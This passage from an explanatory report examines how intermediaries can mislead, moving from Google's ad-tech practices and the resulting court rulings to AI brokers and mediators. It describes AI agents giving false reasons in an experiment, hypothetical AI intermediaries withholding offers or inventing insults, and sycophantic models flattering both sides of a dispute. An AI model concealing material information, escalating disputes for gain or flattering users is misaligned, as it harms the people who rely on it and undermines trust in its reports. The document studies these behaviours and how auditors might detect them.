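AdX doubles its income, the rival loses its only sale and the publisher is 20 cents worse off. Yet AdX's average cut is still exactly 20%, so a publisher that checked its monthly statement against its contract would find nothing wrong. A group of US states led by Texas, which sued Google in 2020, alleged that Google started the programme without telling publishers or advertisers.

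### Project Bernanke

Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, changed the bids. The details come mainly from the Texas-led complaint. Ignoring AdX's cut, suppose two advertisers using Google Ads bid $10 and $8 for a slot, and a buyer using another company's tool bids $5. In an ordinary second-price auction, the first advertiser wins and pays $8. The states alleged that Google Ads held back the $8 bid, so AdX set the price at $5 and the publisher received that amount. Google Ads still charged the winner $8, and the remaining $3 went into a pool.

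Google Ads then spent the pool to win auctions it would otherwise have lost. If its advertiser bid $6 for another slot and an outside buyer bid $6.50, Google Ads could raise the bid, win at $6.50, charge the advertiser $6 and take the other 50 cents from the pool. That publisher earns slightly more, because the outside buyer would have paid only $6. But the outside buyer and the company whose tool it used lose the slot. The states alleged that in a 2015 version, Google pooled the money across publishers, so that one website's losses could pay for purchases from another.

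The $8 charge and the $5 payment resemble the 115 and 85 in the earlier sale, except that Google used the difference to gain market share. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2021 that, according to an internal document from 2013, Google expected $230 million in revenue from Bernanke that year. In its reply to the states, Google acknowledged that it had not told publishers the details of how Bernanke worked. It denied wrongdoing and said that the data it used were comparable to what other buying tools had.

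Google's defence has some merit if Google Ads was simply a bidder, since bidders may choose their tactics without explaining them to the seller. Google Ads also charged the winning advertiser no more than an ordinary auction would have. But the publisher used Google's ad server and sold through Google's exchange, and it could reasonably expect a second-price auction to count the second bid. Whether Bernanke was double-dealing depends largely on whether Google Ads was an independent buyer or part of the same intermediary.

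### What the court found

The Department of Justice and eight states brought a separate case in Virginia in January 2023, and more states joined later. On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a claim about a third market, for advertiser ad networks. CBS News reported that the government also failed to show that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld, which helped it build the business, were anticompetitive.

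The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Response to Google's Final Remedy Proposal* (2025) collects the court's findings on the auction. They cover First Look, Last Look, dynamic revenue sharing on the selling side, and the Unified Pricing Rules of 2019, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for one buyer than for another. The judge found that Google had made a series of changes to its publisher tools that "were not in its publisher customers' best interests". First Look also gave Google data that helped train its bidding models. Project Bernanke isn't in that list, so the ruling shouldn't be cited as support for the allegations about it.

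The case was about competition, and the judge didn't need to decide whether Google had deceived anyone. Some of the practices that the court condemned were public:

| Practice | What publishers knew | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Last Look | The trade press discussed it widely by 2017 | Condemned by the court |
| Dynamic revenue sharing | Nothing at first, according to the Texas-led states | Condemned by the court as a boost to Last Look |
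| Unified Pricing Rules | Google announced them in 2019 | Condemned by the court |
| Project Bernanke | Google acknowledged that it had not disclosed the details | Alleged in the states' complaint |

The Unified Pricing Rules hurt publishers, but they don't meet the definition of double-dealing because Google didn't hide them, so publishers could complain, and many did. Dynamic revenue sharing fits the definition better, at least for the period before publishers knew about it.

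Index Exchange, a rival ad exchange, also alleges that under Project Poirot, which began in 2017, Google's buying tool for large advertisers cut its bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while bidding the full price through AdX. Google says Poirot protected advertisers from overpaying on exchanges that no longer ran true second-price auctions. Lower bids on rival exchanges would fit both accounts, so an investigator would need to check whether Google also cut its bids on exchanges that still ran true second-price auctions.

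### How the practices came to light

The public learned about Bernanke by accident, about eight years after it began. In April 2021 Google filed its reply to the Texas-led states without properly redacting it, and reporters read it before a judge let Google replace it. Later that year the court released a mostly unredacted version of the states' complaint. AdExchanger's *Dominance and collusion* reports that the previously redacted passages included Google's internal description of header bidding as an "existential threat". The states claim that header bidding endangered Google's cut of 19% to 22%.

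The same complaint alleged that Google had promised Facebook lower fees and a speed advantage in return for its support, under a deal called Jedi Blue. A judge dismissed that claim in 2022. Internal documents can reveal a secret programme, but lawyers choose which passages to quote, and an alarming code name doesn't prove much.

Publishers' own data were less useful because they showed what the publisher received but not what the advertiser had paid. The Guardian, a British newspaper, was able to see both prices by buying advertising space on its own website. In 2016 one of its executives said that in the worst cases only 30 pence of each pound it spent came back to it. The next year the Guardian sued Rubicon Project, an exchange that Google did not own, over fees it had allegedly charged to buyers without telling publishers. They later settled. A firm that suspected an AI broker could run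 the same test by buying an item that it was selling through the broker. But the test wouldn't reveal a leak or a side payment, which leave the two prices equal.

### Rules instead of a sale

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code DFP uses to make its final choice between offers. It also asked for the power to force a sale of the rest of DFP if competition didn't return. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order and accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had suggested (PPC Land, 2026). The court unsealed the full 106-page opinion two weeks later.

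The ruling requires AdX to send live bids to rival publishers' ad servers, and both AdX and DFP to work with Prebid, an open-source system for header bidding. Google had already offered to give up First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also committed to stop AdWords from bidding in a discriminatory way and agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. The rules will last six years, and a court-appointed monitor will oversee them. They don't cover DV360, the buying tool in the Poirot allegations.

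The parties filed a joint draft of the final judgment on 2 October 2026, with their disagreements in square brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they still disagreed about deadlines, data rights, the monitor's powers and how soon the rules should apply outside the United States. As of 20 October, the court had not issued the judgment. The Department of Justice has left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

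The European Commission also examined much the same conduct, and in September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion and ordered it to deal with its conflicts of interest. Google offered changes that closely resemble the American rules, and in January 2026 asked an EU court to annul the decision. The Commission had already concluded that rules of conduct would not be enough, because Google had repeatedly altered its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has signalled that a structural remedy appears necessary, but the Commission had not ordered one when the American ruling came out.

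### Separating the businesses or policing them

The government's main argument for a sale was that Google would keep finding new ways to favour itself as long as it owned the ad server, the exchange and the buying tool. Its lawyers wrote that Google changed its illegal behaviour "often in subtle ways that are hard to detect". Even with Last Look banned, Google could get a similar result by answering rivals slightly more slowly or sending them poorer data. In its draft rules, the government had tried to list such tricks in advance, including changes to algorithms and limits on the number of bids. A company that owned only the exchange would have much less reason to use them.

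Google's record in another market supports this worry. In July 2026 a Swedish court ordered Google to pay damages to Klarna, a payments company, for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The court found that the changes Google made in 2017 to comply with an EU decision had never ended the abuse. That suggests a company can operate under a conduct order for years without ending the abuse the order was meant to stop.

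Judge Brinkema found a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. No buyer had committed, and a purchase by a company such as Microsoft would raise antitrust problems of its own. The disruption might also hurt small publishers who use DFP for free. Speed mattered too, because an appeal could have delayed a sale well into 2028, as Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimates. In the opinion, Brinkema expects the conduct rules to be in place within 15 months. PubMatic, an exchange that competes with AdX and is suing Google for damages, said after the ruling that conduct rules would probably bring relief sooner.

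Critics doubt that the rules will hold. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the judge gave too little weight to evidence that Google invented a new tactic each time it dropped an old one. The judge also rejected almost all the provisions against retaliation. That matters for detection because publishers and rival exchanges are the most likely to notice something odd, and many depend on Google for income. When the advertising company Teads sued Google, its largest trading partner, in August 2026, it warned investors that the lawsuit carried a risk of retaliation.

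A sale is easiest to justify for practices that needed the ad server and the exchange to work together. Last Look depended on DFP passing other exchanges' offers to AdX, and a separate owner of AdX would have had no special claim to them. A sale would have done less about Bernanke, because Google Ads changed its own bids before they reached AdX and could have held back a second bid from an exchange with a different owner. Publishing DFP's final auction code would not have exposed Bernanke, because that code only handles the offers it receives. The Guardian's dispute with Rubicon shows that an independent exchange can also face accusations of hidden fees.

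Catching a scheme like Bernanke requires comparing what each advertiser paid with what each publisher received, sale by sale. Google has both figures. The government had asked for an independent trustee with full access to Google's source code, which would help explain any gap between the two figures. How much the court's monitor will be able to see is still unsettled.

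## Selective relaying: what gets left out or changed

An intermediary can mislead without saying anything false. In the earlier sale, the broker never lied to the seller but kept quiet about the buyer's offer of a quick close. *DECOR* (2026) presents a system for auditing deception by language models. It draws on a theory of human communication in which omitting or burying critical information is one of four ways to deceive, along with distorting facts, changing the subject and being obscure.

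But every intermediary leaves things out, and the parties often want it to. An omission or change is selective relaying only if it meets three conditions:

- The recipient might have acted differently if they had seen the original.
- No promise of confidentiality, and no instruction from the parties, covers it.
- The pattern of omissions and changes serves the intermediary or one side.

Inventing an offer that nobody made is double-dealing instead, and rewording a message to inflame a quarrel is manufactured escalation.

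In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition for AI agents that report to a single user. They count a missing fact as concealment if it was material, the agent already knew it, and the report implied completeness or otherwise called for the fact. By that standard, an intermediary that writes "here is everything the buyer said" can leave out less than one that writes "here are the buyer's main points".

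### Four cases

| Case | Would it have mattered? | Did a promise or instruction cover it? | Whom did it serve? | Selective relaying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator keeps the seller's minimum of 80 secret | Yes | Yes | The seller | No |
| A summary leaves out a remark about parking | Probably not | No | Nobody | No |
| An AI system turns "only a crook would ask that" into "the price is too high" | Perhaps | Depends on what the parties agreed | Depends on whether it softens both sides' messages | Sometimes |
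| A broker holds back an offer until the seller has accepted a lower one | Yes | No | The broker's favoured buyer | Yes |

Anger can be useful information, because a seller who knows the buyer is furious may expect them to walk away. If an AI system tones down only the buyer's complaints, the seller sees less reason to concede. Some people choose filtering, but a parent who picks a co-parenting app that filters out hostility has agreed to have insults removed, and perhaps not legal threats.

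A late message can do as much harm as a missing one. Suppose a new buyer offers 112 at nine in the morning, and the broker forwards the offer unchanged at two, an hour after the seller accepted 105 from one of the broker's regular clients. The delay would be innocent if the new buyer had asked the broker to wait until a bank confirmed the money. An investigator therefore needs the times of both messages and any instructions that came with them.

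A mediator may protect a confidence by staying silent, but not by misleading the other side. If the buyer confides a Friday deadline, the mediator may decline to discuss the buyer's timing, but may not tell the seller that the buyer is in no hurry. AI agents may have trouble with this distinction. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees had confided to other coworkers that they would not work with a certain colleague because of past harassment, and another agent kept asking their agents for reasons. Among the agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave a false reason or presented a true but secondary consideration as the real one, although nobody had told them to deceive.

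The agents revealed the preference in 71% of cases with no confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. Each agent represented one person, so the experiment doesn't show how a mediator with duties to both sides would behave. But it suggests that an operator who wants an AI mediator to keep secrets should say so explicitly and check what it says in place of them.

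### When silence is informative

Economists have argued that withholding information should often fail. Suppose a van is equally likely to be worth 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100, and a broker who secretly favours the seller has an inspection report that gives its true value. The broker can show the report or hide it, but can't fake it. The buyer knows the report exists and will pay whatever the van seems to be worth on average.

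If the buyer learned nothing from silence, a van without a report would sell for 80, the average of all five values. The broker would then show any report of 90 or 100. The buyer can work this out, and so takes silence to mean a value of 60, 70 or 80, which average 70. The broker now has a reason to show a report of 80. The remaining two values average 65, so the broker also shows a report of 70. Only a broker with the worst report stays silent, and the buyer pays 60.

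This unravelling stops if the buyer isn't sure there is a report. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that nobody inspected the van. Silence might then come from a broker with nothing to show, so the buyer will pay about 76. A broker with a report of 60 or 70 does better by hiding it. A buyer who has never heard of inspections pays the full 80.

People who deal through an intermediary are often in this last position. A seller who hears nothing about a quick close cannot tell whether the buyer never offered one or the broker didn't pass the offer on. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a similar gap inside teams of AI agents. Whatever a subordinate agent reads becomes private information, because its supervisor sees only the output. The paper compares such gaps to those in the used-car market,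 where a seller of a good car can reassure buyers with a warranty that would be expensive to honour on a bad one.

An intermediary that admits it is withholding something restores some of the recipient's ability to draw conclusions. In a transcript from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a buyer asks an AI agent for the lowest price the seller of a Honda Civic would take. The agent replies that it can't share the seller's minimum but will pass on an offer, so the buyer knows that it is holding something back. A count of the messages each side sent, or signed originals, would also reveal that messages were withheld when the recipient doesn't know to ask about them. Even then, the agent may be keeping a legitimate promise of confidentiality, so the recipient shouldn't always assume the worst.

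### How much an honest model loses

Before treating a missing claim as suspicious, an investigator needs to know how much a language model leaves out when it has no reason to favour anyone. None of the experiments that measure this used an intermediary between two negotiating parties, but they involve the same tasks, summarising and relaying messages.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, for concise summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant that kept all necessary details. Human annotators found that 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one whole turn of the conversation, most often from the middle. When any missing detail counted, 73.4% were incomplete. However, few readers would want a summary that included every detail, and which details are necessary depends on the reader.

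Models also change what they keep. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. In a negotiation, the same tendency could turn "we could pay 110 if the board agrees" into "they will pay 110". In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, the model several times reported that a patient had received a drug when the doctor had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give.

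The losses grow when one model summarises another's summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 relays by a Gemini model, telling it each time to share "the important parts". On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived. The city's name always survived, but a single relay removed half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase". People who read the final versions remembered fewer of the facts but found the text more credible, so a recipient may not notice that anything is missing.

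*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of such chains, in which every relay multiplies the strength of a signal by the same fraction. If each relay keeps 90%, 59% (0.9<sup>5</sup>) is left after five. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, most of the loss instead came in the first 20 relays, and little changed after that. The early relays therefore matter most, and a negotiation may involve only one or two.

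A long negotiation can contain a hidden chain of summaries, each based on the last, if the intermediary keeps a running summary and rewrites it after each message. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied a similar problem with AI agents that took turns at small puzzle worlds and left each other notes of up to 300 characters. In the worlds where the agents lost the most, one model's notes stated 24% of the rules when it worked from the previous note and 47% when it could reread the full record. An operator can therefore avoid much of the loss by having the AI system reread the original messages each time it updates the summary.

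An honest system can also leak a secret when one agent hands information to another. According to *Facts Without Rules* (2026), the handoff can preserve a fact but lose the label specifying who may see it. The next agent then discloses the fact because it has no indication that it shouldn't.

### Uneven losses without a motive

These losses may fall more heavily on the party with the weaker case, even if the intermediary favors neither side. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put competing political arguments into one text, 25% of the content of the strong arguments survived 100 relays, compared with 14% for the weak ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally, at 19% and 20%.

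Emotions were also preserved unevenly. Posts that expressed anger still did so in 94% of the chains after 100 relays, but in only 59% once the model rewrote them for a human reader, often with a hopeful tone. This suggests an AI system may soften an angry message just because a person will read it.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured who was left out when five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates. They reconstructed each speaker's points from the summary and compared them with the speech. Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less accurately. Speakers of languages other than English were also represented less accurately, and left-of-centre parties more accurately. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order, but summarising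 each speech separately and then combining the results reduced that bias.

### A judgment without its reasons

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, examined what happens to a slanted judgment as it moves from agent to agent. The agents rated their support for each of 32 attempts to recall Taiwanese politicians from office, on a scale from −1 to +1. They worked in chains of three, with each agent passing its rating and reasons to the next. All three had the same official evidence, but only the first agent also saw ten real social media comments, most of which favoured the recall.

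The comments moved the first agent's rating by 0.171. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, a drop of 54%. It shrank because the later agents compared the message with their own evidence and moved part of the way back to the judgment they would have reached alone, not because the message degraded. People who negotiate through an intermediary usually lack this protection, because they have no independent record of what the other side said.

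In a further test, when agents passed on ratings without reasons, the later agents' average departure from their own judgments fell from 0.097 to 0.021. When they passed on reasons without ratings, it was 0.067. If people respond similarly, an intermediary could weaken one side's case by passing on its position without the explanation. For example, a seller may dismiss "The buyer offers 95" if the intermediary leaves out "and can close within a week", even though the shortened message is accurate.

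### Comparing the two sides claim by claim

An auditor who has both the original messages and the delivered versions can measure uneven treatment in four steps:

1. Split each message into separate claims. "I can pay 95 and close on Friday if the survey is clean" contains a price, a date and a condition. Reasons count as claims too.
2. Set aside any claim that a promise or instruction covers. The AI system in Yang and Nyarko's experiment kept its interviews confidential and showed the parties only a proposed deal, so without this step it would score close to zero for doing what it had promised.
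3. Mark each remaining claim as intact, changed or missing at the moment the recipient made a decision.
4. Compare the share of claims that arrived intact from each side.

Suppose 34 of the seller's 40 claims arrive intact (85%), but only 22 of the buyer's 40 (55%). The other 24 claims did not, 6 from the seller and 18 from the buyer. If the side made no difference, the auditor would expect about 12 from each. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the auditor wrote all 80 claims on cards, shuffled them and drew 24 to fail, a split at least as uneven as 6 and 18 would occur in about 0.7% of shuffles, or one in 150.

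The calculation assumes that each claim survives or is lost independently of the others, which is often untrue because a summary can drop a whole message. If the claims came in pairs that were always kept or lost together, the comparison would effectively be 17 of 20 against 11 of 20. A gap that large would then occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence would be much weaker.

A difference in delivery rates that is too large to be luck can still come from an intermediary that isn't trying to favor either side. Suppose the seller makes 30 plain factual claims and 10 qualifications, while the buyer makes 10 plain factual claims and 30 qualifications. An intermediary that delivers every plain fact and 40% of the qualifications from each side will deliver 34 of the seller's 40 claims and 22 of the buyer's 40. The auditor should therefore compare facts with facts and qualifications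 with qualifications, and also account for message order and language.

Marking the claims is laborious, and programs that could do it are still unreliable. An omission also leaves nothing in the delivered text to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tries to detect omissions by changing one fact in the original and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without it, the method identified the summary that omitted it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that compared only the texts and 50% for guessing. Adjusting for the method's sensitivity to changes in wording alone lowered its score to between 59% and 62%. These tests used fairly small models.

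Even perfect marking would miss changes in emphasis. In the Taiwanese experiment, only 4.9% of the first agents' explanations repeated a claim from the comments. Those that repeated no claim still shifted by 0.147, and the explanations became more negative in tone.

### Why one claim can outweigh twenty

Counting claims gives a remark about packaging the same weight as an offer. In the earlier sale, a quick close was worth 6 to the seller and cost the buyer 1. At a price of 95 with a quick close, the seller gains 21 and the buyer 24, compared with 20 each at a price of 100 without one. If the broker never mentions the quick close and the sale goes through at 100, the parties lose 5 between them, while a broker on a 2% commission earns only 0.10 more.

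Suppose the auditor gives the quick-close offer a weight of 50 and each of the buyer's other 39 claims a weight of 1, for a total of 89 points:

| What the broker drops | Claims delivered | Weighted share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| The quick-close offer | 39 of 40 (98%) | 39 of 89 points (44%) |
| Twenty minor details | 20 of 40 (50%) | 69 of 89 points (78%) |

The weights can decide the result, so the auditor should set them before finding out which claims arrived. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in hospital summaries, first estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence, based on clinicians' past summaries, and then checks whether the new summary covers it. Mediation has few public records to learn from, so an auditor could instead show the original claims to experienced negotiators and ask which ones would have changed their decision.

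They should also say whom each omission helps, because a side can benefit when its own claims go missing. If the broker drops the buyer's admission of a Friday deadline, for example, the buyer benefits. Eighteen missing claims from the buyer could include ten arguments for a lower price, whose omission hurts the buyer, and eight signs of desperation, whose omission helps.

Fisher's test doesn't help when a case rests on one missing offer, because a single omission can't show a pattern. The auditor instead has to find out when the offer arrived, whether the buyer had asked the broker to hold it, and what the broker stood to earn from the deal that went ahead without it.

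## Manufactured escalation: making a dispute worse on purpose

Some third parties don't want a quarrel to end. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the German sociologist Georg Simmel described three roles a third party can play.

Simmel observed that each side's anger in a dispute provokes the other's. An impartial mediator breaks this cycle and helps the two sides agree by passing on what each wants without the passion. The *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices", instead benefits from a quarrel that others started. For example, when two large parties in a parliament are evenly matched, a small one can demand major concessions in return for its votes.

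In the last role, which Simmel called *divide et impera* (divide and rule), the third party causes the quarrel to profit from it. Venice wanted the estates of nobles on the mainland, so it gave high titles to young or lesser nobles. The older families took offence, disturbances followed, and Venice legally confiscated the offenders' estates. Simmel thought such a schemer did best by using "invisible threads", so that the two sides would blame each other.

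An AI system that carries every message between two parties could easily manufacture escalation, which means making their dispute worse than direct contact would have, for its own benefit or that of one side. "Worse" can mean more hostile, longer, more expensive or less likely to end in agreement. In the earlier sale, the intermediary that billed by the round manufactured escalation by inventing an insult. If the buyer and seller would have fought for just as long without it, it would only have been a *tertius gaudens*, a third party that profits from a dispute. An intermediary can also escalate on behalf of one party, such as a buyer who has found a cheaper item and may want the talks to collapse in a way that makes the seller look responsible.

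Comparing an intermediary with direct contact is an imperfect test. Some divorcing couples fight whenever they communicate directly, so an intermediary could drag out their case for months and still do better than they would have alone. In such cases, it is fairer to compare the result with what an honest intermediary would have achieved.

### How a message can start a fight

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2012) analyses a formal model in which two players each choose between an aggressive and a peaceful action, without knowing how aggressive the other is. A third party with its own agenda sends a public message before they choose. If aggression by one player makes aggression more attractive to the other, a third party that wants conflict can provoke both players and leave them worse off.

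A simplified example shows why this can work on reasonable people. Suppose a buyer and a seller in a dispute can each compromise or fight:

- If both compromise, each gains 10.
- If both fight, each gains 3.
- If only one fights, that one gains 8 and the other gains nothing.

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer will compromise. The seller expects to gain 7 by compromising and 6.5 by fighting, so they would compromise. If the intermediary then reports an insult from the buyer and the seller lowers the estimate to 50%, the expected gain is 5 from compromising and 5.5 from fighting, so the seller fights. If the intermediary does the same to the buyer, both sides act sensibly on what they believe and fight, and each gains 3 instead of the 10 they would have gained if both had compromised.

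Manufactured escalation fails when aggression makes the other side back down. Negotiation research that Hale and Gratch review suggests that a show of anger can win concessions in ordinary deal-making, but that people in a dispute often answer anger with anger and become entrenched. An intermediary trying to cause a deadlock would therefore probably find it easier in a refund dispute than in a first sale.

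### Real anger and unwelcome advice

An honest intermediary may deliver a message that makes a dispute worse. If the buyer writes "you cheated me" and the seller receives those words, the message does the same damage it would have done if sent directly. Hale and Gratch also cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they promoted the free expression of emotion. But an intermediary that delivers every accusation and drops the apologies is inflaming the dispute, even if each message it delivers is genuine.

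Honest advice can also prolong a dispute. A seller may angrily break off talks for a week after hearing that their evidence is weak. A buyer may refuse to settle after learning that a court would probably award more than the seller is offering. Neither warning is manufactured escalation if the mediator has good grounds for it and would have given it under any fee arrangement. An auditor could check what the mediator knew at the time and whether it was equally frank with the other side.

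### What AI mediators do to a dispute

Current evidence suggests that AI mediators usually calm people down when they are instructed to help. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 55 of the human sellers had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, 50 had a novice human mediator and 59 had no mediator. A language model rated the negative emotion in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. The sellers' average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. It did not fall significantly when a human mediator spoke.

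Mediators tend to step in when people are angry, and anger often fades without help. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had a model mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so the AI mediator's messages probably did some of the calming.

The effect on deadlock is much less clear. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). With groups this small, a gap between the AI mediator and no mediator would be statistically significant only if it reached about 18 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

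Hale and Gratch also added up both sides' points to see whether the mediators helped them find better deals. The AI mediator's advantage over the human ones tended to grow as the two sides' priorities diverged, which leaves more room for trade-offs, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (standardised coefficient 0.37, p = 0.056). The comparison left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show whether the AI mediator did better than direct talks.

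An AI mediator can also hinder agreement. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play all the parties in six training exercises from Harvard Law School's negotiation programme. Another model scored how much the parties agreed. The table shows the average rise in agreement from the start of the talks to the end, in percentage points. The "social" mediator had instructions to look for problems such as distrust and misunderstanding before deciding whether to speak.

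| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic AI mediator | Social AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator added about 4 points both when the parties were accommodating and when they were competing. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator, although neither had any reason to sabotage the talks. Each average covers only 30 conversations, so some of the differences may be noise. Liu and colleagues also found that agreement often fell right after a mediator's best-judged remarks. They suggest that some parties rejected even good proposals, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open. An investigator who looked only at the next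 few messages could mistake the drop in agreement for sabotage.

Calmer language doesn't always mean that a dispute is closer to ending. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 heated Reddit discussions and had language models write messages to calm them. They used a small language model to simulate the users' replies, and report that these contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks but were nearly as argumentative as before. Yang and Nyarko cite a similar result from a 2023 study of real people, in which a language model reworded one person's messages in a heated political exchange. The other person had a better experience, but neither person changed their views.

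None of these experiments gave a mediator a reason to inflame a dispute. The research literature doesn't appear to contain a case of an AI intermediary doing so on purpose, though news reports or AI incident databases might. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because the people in such a dispute would probably blame each other.

### How flattery can harden both sides

An AI system could also inflame a dispute without anyone planning it, by telling each side what it wants to hear. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on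 average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%.

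These figures probably overstate the harm that flattery does by itself. The live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison, an AI system that presents several points of view and takes no side. Its main finding, stated in the title, is about how people feel about dealing with others, not whether they make peace after a quarrel.

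The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. That could be especially harmful in a mediator, whose job includes explaining each side to the other.

The final version in *Science* (2026) adds an experiment with 801 people, half of whom believed a human had written the response. Flattery affected both halves about equally, so telling people they are talking to an AI may not protect them. It had a larger effect on those who considered the adviser objective, so flattery from a mediator advertised as neutral might do more damage than flattery from an ordinary chatbot.

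Suppose the two sides in a lawsuit over 100 consult the same AI assistant in separate private conversations. The chances are even, and a trial would cost each side 10. With accurate advice, the claimant expects to come away with 40 (half of 100, minus costs) and the defendant expects to lose 60. Any settlement between 40 and 60 is better for both than a trial. The table shows what happens as the assistant makes each side more confident:

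| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Least the claimant would accept | Most the defendant would pay | Room for a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | None |

Ten percentage points of extra confidence on each side is enough to leave no room for a settlement. The assistant has not passed on a secret or altered a message, and each conversation would look supportive to anyone who read it alone. Comparing the two would reveal that the assistant had encouraged both sides to expect victory.

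No experiment has yet tested this whole chain of events. Cheng and colleagues advised only one person in each conflict, and they asked about intentions but did not observe whether anyone reconciled. The closest evidence is from Bergen and Kraus, whose students came to see the issues in a roommate quarrel as slightly more important after talking to an AI system that affirmed what they said. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found evidence against it in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 decision settings, and although the advice was sycophantic, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. On average, people seem to have learned from the advice and allowed for the flattery. If the two sides in a lawsuit did the same, the assistant could bring them closer. But each side in a quarrel has a stake in believing that it is right, which may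 make flattery harder to discount.

Flattery of this kind isn't manufactured escalation, because nobody worsens the dispute for gain, but the operator may still benefit from it. In both 2025 experiments, people who received flattering responses rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI model again. If an operator learns that flattery is prolonging its customers' disputes and keeps the flattery because they return more often, it is deliberately profiting from the harm.

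### Comparing the original messages with the delivered ones

If the intermediary rewords messages, an auditor can score the hostility of each message as sent and as delivered, then subtract the first score from the second. The difference is positive when, for example, "I'm not comfortable with clause 4" arrives as "the buyer finds clause 4 insulting".

An average can hide the few changes that matter. Suppose an intermediary lowers the hostility of 38 out of 40 messages by 0.06 each and raises that of the other two by 0.5 each. Hostility falls by 0.03 on average, so the intermediary appears to be calming the dispute. But if the two sharpened messages arrived just before the seller had to answer an offer, they could still have wrecked the deal. The auditor should also look at the largest increases and when they occurred.

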